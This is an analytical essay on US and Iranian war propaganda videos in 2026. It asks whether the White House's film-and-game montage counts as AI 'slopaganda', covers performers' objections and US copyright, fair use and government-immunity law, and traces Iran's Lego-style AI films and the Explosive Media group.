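The part of the definition about AI did not change. "Add generative artificial intelligence and the result is slopaganda," Alfano and Klincewicz wrote. Oxford University Press chose slopaganda as its word of the year on 1 December 2026, and its definition also requires AI. *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (Heaton, 2026) defines the word as low-quality propaganda "produced using generative artificial intelligence" that spreads widely online.

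The April essay by the researchers who coined "slopaganda" opens with a White House video that is recognisably the montage. It then turns to AI-generated pictures of attacks on Tel Aviv and to Iran's Lego videos, before welcoming the reader to the "brave new world of slopaganda". A reader could reasonably conclude that the White House video was the first example, but under the researchers' own definition it counts only if AI generated it.

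The evidence suggests that the video was made without AI. Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes* says that the administration's video game supercuts "appeared to be made without AI enhancements". This judgement is based on appearances, and the montage uses more film than video game footage, but the method is the same. The recognisable actors and characters come from existing works, and the strike footage appears to come from the military.

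Brooking, however, told the Reuters Institute that the White House's supercuts include "periodic uses of AI". He did not say which videos he meant, and the account posted many. The Reuters Institute article contrasts the White House's use of film and game clips with the approach of the Iranian side, which it says has "fully embraced" AI-generated media.

Craig Silverman's remark about how quickly the White House could now make such clips is limited evidence of how this one was made. *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026), Interaksyon's reprint of Coster and Reid's Reuters report, quotes him referring only to "one of these tools", which could mean an ordinary video editing app as well as AI. He was also describing what someone at the White House could do, and did not claim to know what anyone there had done.

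The editors might have used AI software to find clips, cut them to the beat or remix the music. That would not make Tom Cruise's face AI-generated, so the 2025 definition would still exclude the video. Oxford's looser phrase "produced using" might cover a video that people assembled with a lot of help from generative AI, but nobody has shown that the montage was made that way.

On the available evidence, the montage is propaganda but not slopaganda as either Oxford or the people who coined the word define it. Trump's "King Trump" video of October 2025 is a much clearer case of slopaganda, and Alfano and Klincewicz use it as an example. Critics who use the term loosely may only mean that the montage is crude and shoddy. The Reuters Institute's phrase "AI and non-AI slop" covers that looser meaning without implying that AI made the video.

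News coverage has often been less careful. IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions* gives a figure for "AI-generated content" promoting the war and, in the next sentence, describes the White House's habit of splicing strike footage with *Call of Duty* and *Grand Theft Auto*. 404 Media's *Iran Is Winning the AI Slop Propaganda War* includes the same game memes in what it calls an "AI slopaganda proxy war". Readers of either article could easily conclude that AI made the White House's game videos.

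The montage arguably belonged to a propaganda war in which AI played a large part, since it competed for attention on the same platforms as AI-generated videos. But AI doesn't explain why it drew so many viewers. Brooking told Axios that instantly recognisable images can reach people who would otherwise ignore content about the war, whether or not AI made them. The montage used images of Iron Man and Superman without permission.

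The label also affects what people might do about such videos. Alfano and Klincewicz recommend teaching people to spot the signs of AI, watermarking AI-generated content and making technology companies help pay for regulation and education. They also advise checking sources, which would help a little with the montage because a curious viewer could look for the original strike footage. Watermarks and AI detection would not help at all, because the actors did perform those scenes and American weapons probably did hit those targets.

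## Objections from the people whose work was used

Ben Stiller, who directed and co-wrote *Tropic Thunder*, asked the White House on X to remove its clip of Tom Cruise from the film. He posted the request on Friday 6 March, the day after the montage went up. "We never gave you permission," he wrote, adding that he wanted no part in the White House's "propaganda machine", according to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller Tells White House to Remove ‘Tropic Thunder’*.

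Dan Green, whose voice shouts "Now end this!" near the end of the montage, objected on 7 March. He wrote that the White House had "used my voice to encourage violence in Iran" and had taken *Yu-Gi-Oh!* far from the story that its creator, Kazuki Takahashi, was telling. Takahashi drowned in 2022 while trying to rescue swimmers, but there is good evidence that he would have agreed with Green. Iikura-Gross (2026), in *Pokémon Company Issues Statement on White House's Use of Pokémon Imagery*, found a note that Takahashi published in May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq. Under the words "War is bad!" he wrote that killing and wounding people was unforgivable, whatever the reason.

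Steve Downes, who voices Master Chief in *Halo*, followed on 8 March. The montage uses his line about "finishing this fight" from the end of *Halo 2: Anniversary*, where the fight is against aliens invading Earth. Downes wrote that nobody had consulted him and that he did not endorse the video or its message. He called it "disgusting and juvenile war porn" and demanded that its producers remove his voice immediately, according to PC Gamer's *Master Chief voice actor demands White House remove his voice* (2026).

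None of the objectors seems to have got what he asked for. The montage was still up when PC Gamer reported on Downes, and Iikura-Gross found that the White House had not removed it or the SpongeBob and *Grand Theft Auto* videos.

The singer Kesha had already condemned the use of her song "Blow" in a military video. Communications director Steven Cheung replied that singers "keep falling for this", since each complaint brought "more attention and more view counts to our videos", Military Times (2026) reported. He may have been right about the views, but officials later deleted the TikTok with Kesha's song.

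### What the owners did

The companies that own the works said much less than the performers. The official *Yu-Gi-Oh!* account objected most strongly, stating that nobody connected with the manga or anime was involved and that the White House had no permission. The Japanese version of the statement mentioned the unauthorised use in its first sentence, according to SoraNews24. The statement, as quoted there, included no request to remove the clip.

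The Pokémon Company used almost the same words that week about a different White House post, which showed the box art of a *Pokémon* game altered to read "Make America Great Again".

Microsoft, which owns *Halo* and *Call of Duty*, ignored several outlets' requests for comment in 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security used *Halo* to promote immigration enforcement. The A.V. Club's *Microsoft mum about ICE co-opting Halo imagery* contrasts this with the reaction of Marcus Lehto, a co-creator of the series, who called the government's posts "absolutely abhorrent". Nintendo had not commented on the White House's *Wii Sports* video when Automaton published *White House now using Nintendo Wii Sports gameplay clips* (2026). Ynet's *Meme warfare* reported that it was unclear whether the White House had permission to use the film and television clips, and the press reports on Stiller's complaint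 quote no studio.

The silence of the National Football League (NFL) is the most surprising, because the league is usually strict about its footage. NBC Sports' *NFL stays silent on use of copyrighted content* reported that NBC can show highlights in a live programme but must replace them with still images before putting excerpts online. The league did not reply when NBC Sports and the Washington Post asked about "Touchdown", the White House's football video. EssentiallySports' *Sixteen Thousand Americans Sign Petition Calling NFL to Take Action* reported that more than one player in the video wanted it taken down, and that some 16,000 people had signed a petition asking the league to act.

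Don McGowan, former chief legal officer of The Pokémon Company, gave a frank explanation for this kind of silence when discussing the September 2025 deportation video that used the *Pokémon* theme. He said that the company was "INSANELY publicity-shy", that many of its US executives held green cards, and that the fuss would pass in a few days. McGowan called himself "the most trigger-happy CLO I've ever met" and said that even he would leave it alone. Above the Law's *Gotta Deport 'Em All* (2025), which quotes him, points out that silence is risky too, because fans may take it for approval and the government may make more such videos. A company with business before the government has an obvious reason for caution, but nobody at Microsoft, Nintendo or the NFL has said that this was the motive.

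### Why an actor usually can't forbid a clip

A film's copyright owner, normally a company, decides who may copy it. Hundreds of people contribute to a film, so the studio has them sign contracts that make their contributions "works made for hire", and the law then treats the studio as the author. Actors receive a fee, and sometimes a share of the profits, but usually don't own any copyright in the scene. Hollywood directors and writers generally don't either, so Stiller may never have had the legal power to give or refuse the permission he mentioned.

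An American appeals court ruled on a harsher case in 2015. The actor Cindy Lee Garcia had taken a small part in what she thought was an adventure film, but the producer dubbed over her lines and used the scene in *Innocence of Muslims*, a video attacking Islam. Garcia received death threats. The judges sympathised but held that she had no copyright in her five-second performance and could not use copyright law to make YouTube remove the video.

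Wccftech's *Disgusting and Juvenile War Porn* observed that forcing the White House to remove the *Halo* material would be up to Microsoft and Xbox, not the voice actors. Kenny Bell, a former receiver whose hit in a 2012 college game appears in "Touchdown", told the Washington Post that he doubted he could use the clip himself, "because I don't own it". He wanted the league and the broadcasters to treat the White House as they would treat him.

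### Whether a few seconds is fair use

An owner who sued would probably face a defence of fair use, the American rule that lets people copy parts of a protected work without permission for some purposes. Judges weigh four factors, and no fixed number of seconds is always safe. *Litigating Fair Use* (Cendali, 2024) repeats an old description of fair use as among the "most troublesome" doctrines in copyright. A court would have to consider each work in the montage separately. The *Tropic Thunder* clip, assumed here to last about three seconds, is a good example.

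The first fair use factor in the statute is the purpose and character of the use, and both sides have plenty to say about it. Rebecca Tushnet, who teaches First Amendment law at Harvard, thinks the law favours the White House. She was discussing the football video, whose argument she summarised as "Sports and killing people are fun things that Americans are good at", according to AlterNet. She found this repulsive but still an argument, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Ex-NFL players don't want Trump using them to sell the Iran war* (2026) quotes her as saying that "courts are much more willing to find fair use" once someone is making an argument. The montage makes a similar argument with film heroes.

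A studio could answer that the White House wasn't commenting on *Tropic Thunder* and only wanted its star and its energy. In 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that a new meaning does not by itself make copying fair. That makes *Hughes v. Benjamin* less useful to the White House than it first appears, because the copying in that case was part of the criticism. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Transformative Editing as Fair Use Under Copyright* explains that the judge accepted as fair use a political video made entirely of clips from a woman's video, under a title that mocked her.

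Reason's *The Trump Administration's Deportation Reels Keep Getting Copyright Strikes*, written before the war, argues that government promotion and recruitment advertising would probably count as commercial use, which weakens the fair use defence. This argument seems less persuasive for the montage, which doesn't sell anything or recruit anyone. Even making a profit doesn't settle the matter. According to Vondran Legal, the court in a dispute over funeral footage in Netflix's *Tiger King* accepted that Netflix was a business but noted that it wasn't exploiting the market for funeral videos.

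The nature of the original work favours the studio, because the law protects invented stories more strongly than factual material. This may weigh heavily in a dispute over political use. In *Political Fair Use*, Smith (2021) examined cases about political uses of copyrighted works and concluded that the nature of the original seemed to have an "outsized influence" on how courts judged all four fair use factors.

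The amount taken favours the White House, since three seconds of a 107-minute film is about one part in 2,000. But courts also consider how important the borrowed part is, so a studio could reply that the editors took a memorable moment.

The remaining factor is the effect on the market. The montage is unlikely to stop people from watching *Tropic Thunder*. A studio's better argument is that it charges for short clips and the White House used one without paying. NBC's arrangement with the NFL shows that people do pay for a few seconds of footage, on terms that differ between live television and the internet. Stiller's disgust at what his film appeared alongside would count for little here, because this factor concerns lost sales and licence fees.

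The White House would have a decent chance of defending its use of the film clip, but its position on music is weaker. The singer Eddy Grant successfully sued Trump's campaign over a 2020 video that used "Electric Avenue" (Trimm, 2025, *Copyright vs. Campaigns*). The song played through most of that video, which was about Joe Biden and did not comment on the song. The White House used its remix of "Techno Syndrome" in much the same way, as backing for pictures on another subject.

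Tushnet's point also comes mostly from disputes over campaigns and private speakers, whom the First Amendment protects from the government. A studio could argue that the government needs no such protection for its own posts. But the fair use statute makes no exception for official speech. According to a 1948 note to the law on suing the government, written when that law covered only patents, the United States may use any defence open to a private party.

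### Takedown notices

Copyright owners who want a post removed quickly usually ask the platform. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, the owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the post. A platform that removes the post promptly is protected from liability for its user's infringement. If the user sends a counter-notice, the platform normally restores the post within about two weeks unless the owner sues for a court order to stop the user.

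Complaints of this kind have worked against Trump before. In 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a doctored video of two toddlers that he had shared, after a parent of one of them complained, according to WHYY's *Facebook and Twitter remove 'racist baby' video posted by Trump*. In 2025 government posts lost songs by MGMT and Tom Petty as well as the one by Jay-Z, Reason reports. Above the Law thought a complaint to the platform was Nintendo's most balanced option over the *Pokémon* video, but warned that when a department's post vanishes, outsiders often can't tell whether the platform or the department removed it. It is also unclear who removed the *Call of Duty* video.

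Two features of the law make takedown notices less reliable against the White House. First, to keep a post down after a counter-notice, an owner has to seek a court order restraining the user, but no court can issue one against the federal government for copyright infringement. In theory, the White House could therefore get a post restored just by filing a counter-notice. Second, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, a service provider's liability for its users' infringement depends on its own actions, such as encouraging infringement, and not on how well it runs its compliance programme, according to Media Law Resource Center's *MediaLawLetter April 2026* (2026). Platforms facing less risk of liability may be slower to act on notices.

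### Suing the United States

Until 1960, copyright owners could not sue the federal government for infringement, because a government is immune from lawsuits unless it agrees to them. Congress agreed to these suits in section 1498(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*. The owner must sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, a court in Washington that hears money claims against the government without a jury. This is the only action available, so a studio can't sue the staff member who edited the video.

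If the claim succeeds, the owner receives "reasonable and entire compensation", which includes at least the minimum that copyright law sets for each work, usually $750. The owner cannot get an injunction (a court order to stop) or attorney's fees, according to a 2005 post by the lawyer William Patry that Knowledge Ecology International reproduces. The owner has three years to sue, until March 2029 for the montage. An agency may also settle a claim before the owner sues. The section excludes claims that arise abroad, so a Japanese company would have to base its case on what the White House did in the United States.

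A copyright owner also can't avoid these limits by suing the government under the DMCA. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held in *Blueport v. United States* that the government had not waived its immunity to such claims, according to Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit addresses scope of immunity waiver for copyright and DMCA claims* (2008).

Copyright owners do sometimes win under Section 1498(b). Frank Gaylord made the sculptures of soldiers at the Korean War memorial in Washington, and the Postal Service put a photograph of them on a stamp without asking him. It issued about 86.8 million of the stamps. Gaylord sued in 2006 and won on liability, but the courts were still considering damages six years later, as Justia's *Gaylord v. United States* (2012) shows. Gaylord could point to stamp sales, but the montage earned no revenue, so a studio would be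 seeking the licence fee for a few seconds of film and paying its own lawyers.

When Reason surveyed the government's 2025 uses of other people's work, no one had sued over them. Outlook Respawn's *Japan Presses U.S. to Stop Using Japanese IP in Political Posts* (August 2026) describes public statements and diplomatic protests but no claim in court. Reason concluded that the government had little incentive to obey the law. That describes the incentives fairly, but it assumes that the posts break the law, which is far from certain for the short clips.

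### Appearing to endorse a war

Most of the performers' complaints had little to do with copyright, and money would not have resolved them. If a studio had sold the White House a licence, the clip would have been legal, but Stiller would still have been in a war video. Ed Reed, a retired Baltimore Ravens player who appears in "Touchdown", responded, "I do not approve this message," according to The Baltimore Banner. Bell said it made him sick to see his play associated with "bombing human beings". Ryan Clark, another former player, objected on behalf of military families, who "don't see war as a sport".

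The closest legal match is the right of publicity, a state-law right that lets people control some uses of their name, voice or likeness. Marquette Today's *History and Tradition in First Amendment Intellectual Property Cases* (2026) criticises courts for stretching it at the expense of free speech. The game show presenter Vanna White won a case over an advertisement that showed only a robot in a blonde wig. Manuel Noriega, the former dictator of Panama, lost one over his appearance in a *Call of Duty* game. Government immunity would again be an obstacle for performers suing the White House. Congress has waived that immunity for false endorsement claims under federal trademark law, but a performer would need to show that viewers were likely to believe he had agreed to take part.

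Most viewers probably didn't believe this, because people know that memes are often made without the permission of those shown in them. Some of the replies to Green accused him of being the one making *Yu-Gi-Oh!* political. Not every athlete objected to the football video, either. Awful Announcing reported that Will Compton, a former Washington linebacker, wrote, "War & football. That's what America does."

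Downes and Green have a stronger complaint than an actor who only glares at the camera, because the editors took lines the two men had spoken about aliens and a card game and made them seem to be about Iran. Even a viewer who knows that neither man agreed to this hears both of them urging on the strikes.

Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, told a parliamentary committee on 17 April that even public institutions should not reproduce copyrighted works without permission. He declined to comment on the *Wii Sports* video's political message. Outlook Respawn, drawing on reporting by the Mainichi Shimbun, said Japan protested at least twice in June through the US embassy in Tokyo, and that officials were by then also warning about damage to the works' image. The State Department would not discuss private diplomatic conversations, and by August the administration had not publicly committed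 to stop using such works.

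## Iran's Lego film and the White House sports videos, 8 to 12 March

Iran, like the White House, used a company's designs without asking. By Sunday 8 March, three days after the montage, a two-minute film about the war was circulating that showed Trump, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the devil as Lego-like figures. Iran's state-run Revayat-e Fath institute released it on state television, according to AFP's *Iran deploys Lego-style animation in propaganda war with US, Israel* (2026). To Vima reported that Lego's Danish maker had nothing to do with such videos.

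The Sunday date comes from Torre News' *Iran deploys Lego VIDEO in PR war against US* (2026). Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard, shared the film on Tuesday 10 March, and most Western coverage began then. The Daily Beast's *Iran Trolls Trump’s Epstein Files Woes in Lego Propaganda Video* (2026) describes the film as AI-generated, so it meets the strict definition of slopaganda, which the montage does not.

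### A school bag and two red buttons

The film opens with Netanyahu and the devil making Trump look through an album labelled "Jeffrey Epstein File". Epstein was a financier and sex offender who died in a Manhattan jail in 2019. He and Trump were once close friends. Trump's name appears several times in the Epstein files that the US Justice Department has released, though being named in them is not in itself evidence of a crime.

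Torre News took the scene to mean that Trump went to war to distract Americans from the files, which would accuse him of deceiving his own voters. It could equally mean that Israel, with the devil's help, is controlling him through blackmail, since The Jerusalem Post (2026) describes the other two as forcing the album on him. The film has no dialogue to settle which reading is right. Kelsey Atherton, an editor at the Center for International Policy, told 404 Media that Iran's videos show a "cartoonish antisemitism" because they attribute ordinary hawkishness to a supernatural evil.

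An enraged Trump hits a red button and launches a missile with an American flag on it. In a classroom, girls in pink headscarves listen to a smiling teacher, who writes "My homeland is my life" on the board. The screen goes dark, then shows a pink backpack and pink shoes in rubble. An Iranian officer picks up the bag and weeps. He takes it to a war room, where it sits on a desk near a picture of the dead Supreme Leader, and presses another red button.

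Most of the rest of the film shows Iran's revenge. Iranian missiles and drones hit a British base in Cyprus, the Burj al-Arab hotel in Dubai, the US embassy in Riyadh and American bases in Bahrain and Iraq. Iran's navy closes the Strait of Hormuz, and stockbrokers despair at the oil price. Netanyahu runs along a tunnel full of rats. Towards the end, a US military plane unloads a coffin draped in the American flag, and drones set an aircraft carrier on fire.

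The Jerusalem Post found that Iran had attacked the places the film shows outside Israel, but that nobody had reported hits on Ben Gurion Airport, the Knesset or Netanyahu's office, which the film also shows under fire. A viewer who remembers the attack on the Dubai hotel from the news could conclude from the film that Iran had destroyed Israel's main airport, even though no viewer will mistake plastic figures for footage.

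The film also mixes fact and invention in its treatment of Minab. An American missile almost certainly hit the school, but there is no evidence that Trump personally aimed at a class of girls, as the film suggests. A closing caption in Persian and English dedicates the film to "the 178 students from Minab". Airwars later identified 123 children among the dead.

Like the White House videos, the film shows somebody making a gesture, followed by an explosion. But it also shows what the first explosion did to the people underneath, which none of the White House clips do. The coffin also contradicts the "Flawless Victory" at the end of the montage. However, the film shows sympathy only for victims in Iran. Nobody finds a bag in the rubble of the Iranian attacks. Jews, Arabs and Israeli soldiers run from those attacks in tears or in panic, and some of them are ethnic caricatures.

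AFP thought the film had no dialogue so that it could reach an international audience, and counted tens of thousands of likes and shares by 10 March. These figures can't be compared directly with the tens of millions of views for the White House clips, because far more people watch a video than like or share it.

Sources disagree about who made the film. The Jerusalem Post used an apparent watermark to attribute it to the Revayat-e Fath institute, which agrees with AFP. But *Lego Propaganda* (Tabriz, 2026) credits a film called "Narrative of Conquest" to Explosive Media, the group behind the later Lego rap videos. Torre News and The Daily Beast call the 8 March film "Narrative of Victory". Both titles are reasonable translations of "Revayat-e Fath", so they probably refer to the same film, and some reporters may have mistaken the institute's name for a title. Ars Technica's *Pro-Iran Explosive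 Media trolls Trump with AI-generated Lego cartoons* (2026) distinguishes the Lego-style videos that Iranian government accounts had posted from Explosive Media's more scripted work. The institute is more likely to have made the film, although a watermark could also mean that it commissioned or distributed someone else's work.

### "STRIKE" and "UNDEFEATED"

On the evening of Wednesday 11 March, the White House posted a 34-second bowling video on X. Its caption was "STRIKE", the bowling term for knocking down all the pins with one ball, according to Politis' *White House Video Shows Iran as Bowling Pins in War Messaging*. The video begins with 2012 broadcast footage of the bowler Pete Weber about to win his fifth US Open title, according to The Daily Beast's *White House Posts Utterly Deranged Bowling Video to Hype Trump’s War*. Weber's shout after that win, "Who do you think you are? I am!",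 had been an internet joke for years.

The video then cuts to a cartoon of scowling bowling pins in a desert. Several have guns, and one holds a sign reading "We won't stop making nuclear weapons." Next the pins are in a bowling alley under the words "Iranian regime officials". A ball painted like the American flag smashes into them while Lynyrd Skynyrd's 1970s rock song "Free Bird" plays. A jet crosses the sky, and real bombing footage follows.

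The sign is unusual for these posts because it puts a reason for the war in the picture. In the *Grand Theft Auto* post, the war aims appeared only in the caption. The White House wrote the sign as an Iranian confession, though Iran has always denied that it wants nuclear weapons. The pins are the closest the sports videos come to showing Iranians. Roger Stahl had complained that the White House's strike videos showed no human beings, and bowling pins hardly change that. By then the war had killed more than 20 Iranian officials and more than 1,300 civilians, according to The New Republic's *Trump Posts Video Showing Iran War as a Wii Sports Game*.

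The New Republic calls the crowd of pins AI-generated, while Atlanta Black Star's *Did They Really Just Go There?* adds the qualifier "reportedly". If AI did make the pins, the bowling video is slopaganda, though the montage prompted much more discussion of that word.

The video had 38 million views by the time Atlanta Black Star reported on it. Some Trump supporters were uncomfortable with it. Ian Miles Cheong, a right-wing commentator who strongly backs Trump, called it "very based" but added, "you guys are supposed to be the White House."

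The White House posted the 52-second *Wii Sports* video on 12 March with the caption "UNDEFEATED". Automaton found that the video also uses the sequel, *Wii Sports Resort*, and that the editors had replaced the title on the opening screen with "Operation Epic Fury". NDTV reports that cartoon players then compete in tennis, golf, baseball, basketball and boxing, and that the video cuts to an American strike each time a player hits a target. The video labels one drone strike "hole in one" and an explosion after a baseball swing "out of the park". The game's cheerful theme music plays throughout.

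"Undefeated" is a more modest boast than "Flawless Victory". A team can concede points and stay undefeated, so the seven American deaths and roughly 140 injuries that The New Republic reported don't contradict it. But the boast was premature, because a team has to finish its matches to earn the word and the war was less than two weeks old. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, objected that the White House was posting such videos while flag-draped coffins were coming home. The Lego film had also used coffins to make this point.

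### The demons in Trump's head

On 12 March, Iran's embassy in The Hague also posted a cartoon on X modelled on *Inside Out*, a 2015 Pixar film in which characters who represent a girl's emotions control her from inside her head. In the embassy's version, a reporter at a press conference asks Trump why he attacked the Minab school. The New Daily (2026) reports that sharp-toothed creatures in his head hiss at him to lie, and ThePrint reports that they frantically slam a "lie" button. Trump obeys. He denies that the United States struck the school, claims that it owns no Tomahawks and adds, "we care deeply about your religion". The cartoon ends with the title "Inside Out: Epstein's Client".

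The real Trump had implied almost the opposite, that other countries also had the missile. The cartoon changes his argument but keeps his conclusion that somebody else had hit the school. It also claims that Trump knew the truth and lied. This goes further than the previous day's news reports, which covered a military inquiry's findings but not what Trump knew when he spoke.

The embassy's text mourns "the 168 innocent schoolchildren" of Minab. Like Axios, it gave the Iranian figure for all the dead as the number of children. Two official Iranian posts that week gave different totals for the dead pupils, 178 and 168, and both were too high. The real number was terrible, and the errors made the videos easier to dismiss.

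404 Media compares the cartoon, which borrows its setting from *Inside Out*, to a Second World War poster of an X-ray of Hitler's brain full of skeletons and snakes. The embassy in The Hague published the cartoon, but it isn't certain that the embassy made it. The New Daily described the same scene in a report on memes going viral in China, where people attributed it to Iran's embassy there.

### Whether Iran was answering the montage

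Revayat-e Fath could have made the Lego film as a reply. The White House posted the montage early on Friday, Tehran time, and the film was circulating by Sunday. Explosive Media has said that its staff, working full time, can make a two-minute video in about 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Legos at War* (2026). Revayat-e Fath may have been slower, but two days may still have been enough. Iran's internet shutdown does not rule out a reply either, because selected pro-government people and companies kept their access, To Vima reports.

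Even the order of the two videos is slightly uncertain. Torre News saw the film spreading on Sunday, but it may have been first shown earlier. Tabriz dates "Narrative of Conquest" to the war's first week, which ended on 6 March. If that is right, and it is the same film, it came out before the montage or within a day of it. But the dates in that article can't all be correct, because it places YouTube's removal of the video before the group announced itself on X on 27 February, the day before the war began.

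Several news organisations described Iran's videos as a response to White House posts. France 24, in a text carried by Asia Pacific Report as *Iran trolls Trump with AI-generated LEGO video* (2026), wrote that the film "appears to be a direct response" to the White House's aggressive digital strategy, meaning its posts in general rather than the montage in particular. In *Iran's war propaganda includes memes directed at Trump*, a radio report for NPR, Kahn (2026) called a Lego video that closely matches the 8 March film "Iran's retort" to the White House's football video of 6 March. The written version, NPR's *Iran's propaganda machine trolls Trump* (2026), says only that the wave of Iranian content accelerated soon after the football video.

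The New World's *Bricks and Slaughter* says Iran "struck back" at the montage with a Lego film, and identifies the montage by its clips from *Top Gun*, *Braveheart* and *Transformers*. But the film it describes is a later one, in which Trump and Netanyahu write out a "Ceasefire Request". Atlanta Black Star wrongly places the Lego film after the White House's bowling and *Wii Sports* videos. AFP had described the film on 10 March, before those videos appeared.

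The press accounts agree that Iran was responding to something but disagree about what. None quotes an Iranian who worked on the 8 March film, and the accounts seem to be based on the order of events and the similarity between the videos. bne IntelliNews' *Iran fights propaganda war with Lego Trump and AI rap* (2026) repeats the point about the football video but adds no independent evidence for it. The same article calls the Lego film Iran's "opening salvo", which does not fit well with the idea that it was a reply.

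Iran had started using foreign popular culture long before the montage, so the resemblance between the two sides' videos is weaker evidence that the montage influenced Iran. On 24 June 2025, near the end of Iran's previous war with Israel, Iran's Channel 3 showed a Lego-style film, which The Jewish Press (2025) described. A horned devil sits at a table with Trump and Netanyahu, and the three plan an attack on a military complex in Isfahan. Iranian crowds fill the streets and missiles rise. Netanyahu phones Trump in desperation while Jewish figures flee to bomb shelters. Iranian missiles wreck towers, ports and air bases in Israel, and people celebrate in Lebanon, Iraq and Yemen. The film ends with the words "We are the ones who control the game" in Hebrew, Persian, Arabic and English.

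Revayat-e Fath had made a similar film in 2025, so it didn't need the White House's example. The 2026 film has the same toys, the same three conspirators and much the same plot. The Epstein album and the school are new, and both came from the news. The 2025 film had already borrowed from the enemy's entertainment, taking its music from *Tehran*, an Israeli spy series.

Iran may have learned from earlier videos made by others. The Jerusalem Post mentions a similar video about successful Mossad operations in Iran, which an unidentified Israeli source published during the same 2025 war. In 2020 China released "Once Upon a Virus", a Lego-style film that mocked the American response to Covid. 404 Media recalls that after the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani that year, a cleric, Shahab Moradi, wondered on Iranian television how Iran could take revenge on a country whose heroes were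 all fictional. "Are we supposed to take out Spider-Man and SpongeBob?" he asked. Six years later the White House put SpongeBob and Superman into its war videos, which fitted the view some Iranians already held of American heroes.

Narges Bajoghli, who studies Iranian media at Johns Hopkins University, offers a different explanation for the change in Iran's style. She told To Vima that the Revolutionary Guard began investing in media companies about a decade ago because its solemn language of martyrdom didn't appeal to wider audiences. Older officials resisted the new style. The war then killed many of the older leaders, and a younger generation got the "green light" to use global pop culture. On this account, the decisive event was the attack of 28 February, and the White House's posts were at most a convenient target. An AP report in Fortune (2026) similarly quotes analysts who trace the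 knowledge of American politics in the videos to a decades-old government programme.

Other Iranian propaganda changed before the montage existed. PolitiFact reports that covert accounts researchers link to Iran switched to messages supporting the regime after the strikes of 28 February. Alfano and Klincewicz, in the essay that Interaksyon republished, likewise write that Iran and its sympathisers "responded to the strikes". That phrase is limited evidence about the Lego clips, because the sentence is about old war footage and AI-generated depictions of attacks on Tel Aviv and American bases, and the essay treats the clips as a more recent development. Alfano and Klincewicz were also summarising events, not investigating their causes. Still, they mention the montage in the sentence before and do not say that Iran was responding to it.

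The film and the cartoon were both presented as tributes to the pupils of Minab, with a dedication at the end of the film and another at the start of the embassy's post. These dedications are also propaganda, and a government that wanted to answer the montage would have good reason to say that it was thinking of dead children instead. But the Lego film's contents fit its dedication. As reporters describe it, the film has no superheroes, video game scores or jokes about the White House's posts, which a reply would be expected to contain. Other Iranian propagandists did use this kind of mockery. A Guard spokesman read out Trump's catchphrases, including "you are fired", and a later Lego video ended with a parody of Trump's social media sign-off.

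The nearest thing to testimony about whether the White House videos influenced the Lego film comes from a member of Explosive Media, although another organisation probably made the film. AIChief's *Iranian Lego AI creators credit 'heart' for viral success* summarises an April interview with The Verge in which the member was asked whether the group's videos were in dialogue with the White House's. The member rejected any comparison with such "childish pieces" and said that people with innocent blood on their hands could not make anything moving. The member plainly knew the White House videos and despised them, but didn't quite deny that they had any influence. The interview tells us little about the Lego film, which was made a month earlier.

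The montage therefore seems unlikely to have caused the Lego film, because Iran already had the format, the characters and a motive. The White House's posts might have affected smaller things, such as when state media promoted the film or how much attention it got from foreign journalists who were by then looking for Iran's side of a "meme war". This is plausible, but it is inferred from a gap of a few days between the posts and the film.

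The embassy's cartoon was more likely a response to Trump's denials about Minab than to the White House's bowling video. It is about those denials, which reporters were challenging that week, and has nothing to do with bowling or bombing. The White House posted the bowling video late in the evening of 11 March, Dutch time, which left about a day at most to make a reply. Going by Explosive Media's figure, that could have been enough. Atlanta Black Star says the embassy was copying the White House's tactics, and it may have been, since both were posting cartoons. But a simpler explanation for the choice of *Inside Out* is that it is the obvious film for a joke about voices in someone's head.

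The idea that the White House was replying to Iran is weaker still. We Got This Covered's *White House 'strikes back' at Iran* makes the claim in its headline but acknowledges that the White House did not explicitly call the bowling video a response to the Lego film. When The Daily Beast asked about the film, a spokesperson attacked the publication instead of discussing the film. Anna Kelly responded to NPR in much the same way later in March, asking why it was writing "puff pieces" about Iran's social media strategy. If the White House had wanted the public to see its videos as replies, it could have said so on these occasions. The bowling video did introduce a cartoon enemy three days after Iran's film began to spread, but the White House had already made football and baseball videos on 6 March, and bowling was an easy next choice because it allowed a pun on "strike".

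## The Explosive Media rap films and the exchange after March

Explosive Media is a small group in Tehran that makes AI-generated rap films with Lego-style figures. It began in June 2025 with one-minute videos of presenters talking in Persian about that month's war with Israel. Few people watched them, according to RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a study by the Canadian government unit that tracks foreign interference. On 7 March 2026, two days after the White House posted the montage, the group switched to English and Lego-style figures. The state television film with Netanyahu and the devil was circulating by 8 March.

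A spokesperson told Al Jazeera that the team had ten members, all between 19 and 25. Al Jazeera's *‘Vengeance for all’* reports that other Iranian creators, including PersiaBoi and Southern Punk, made similar films, and that a Pakistani outlet copied the format before peace talks in Islamabad in April.

### The government as a customer

For weeks the group described itself as totally independent. In April a representative who calls himself Mr Explosive told the BBC, when pressed, that the Iranian government was a "customer". He had already written in Instagram messages that Iranian officials had directly commissioned several projects. The same month, the spokesperson told Al Jazeera that the group makes its films first and state-affiliated outlets buy the ones they like, so "our independence is fully preserved". This is inconsistent with the Instagram messages, because commissioned films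 are ordered before they are made.

RRM Canada describes the group as "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, who represents the Supreme Leader on Iran's top security council. A presenter in more than 20 of the group's Persian videos strongly resembles a man who worked on Jalili's social media during the 2024 presidential campaign. In June 2025 that man appeared on a Telegram account of Jalili's and told its followers to find him at Explosive Media. "Likely" seems fair, but the study's opening claim that it has "directly linked" the films to the Iranian state goes further than this evidence, which would also fit a group of loyalists with good contacts.

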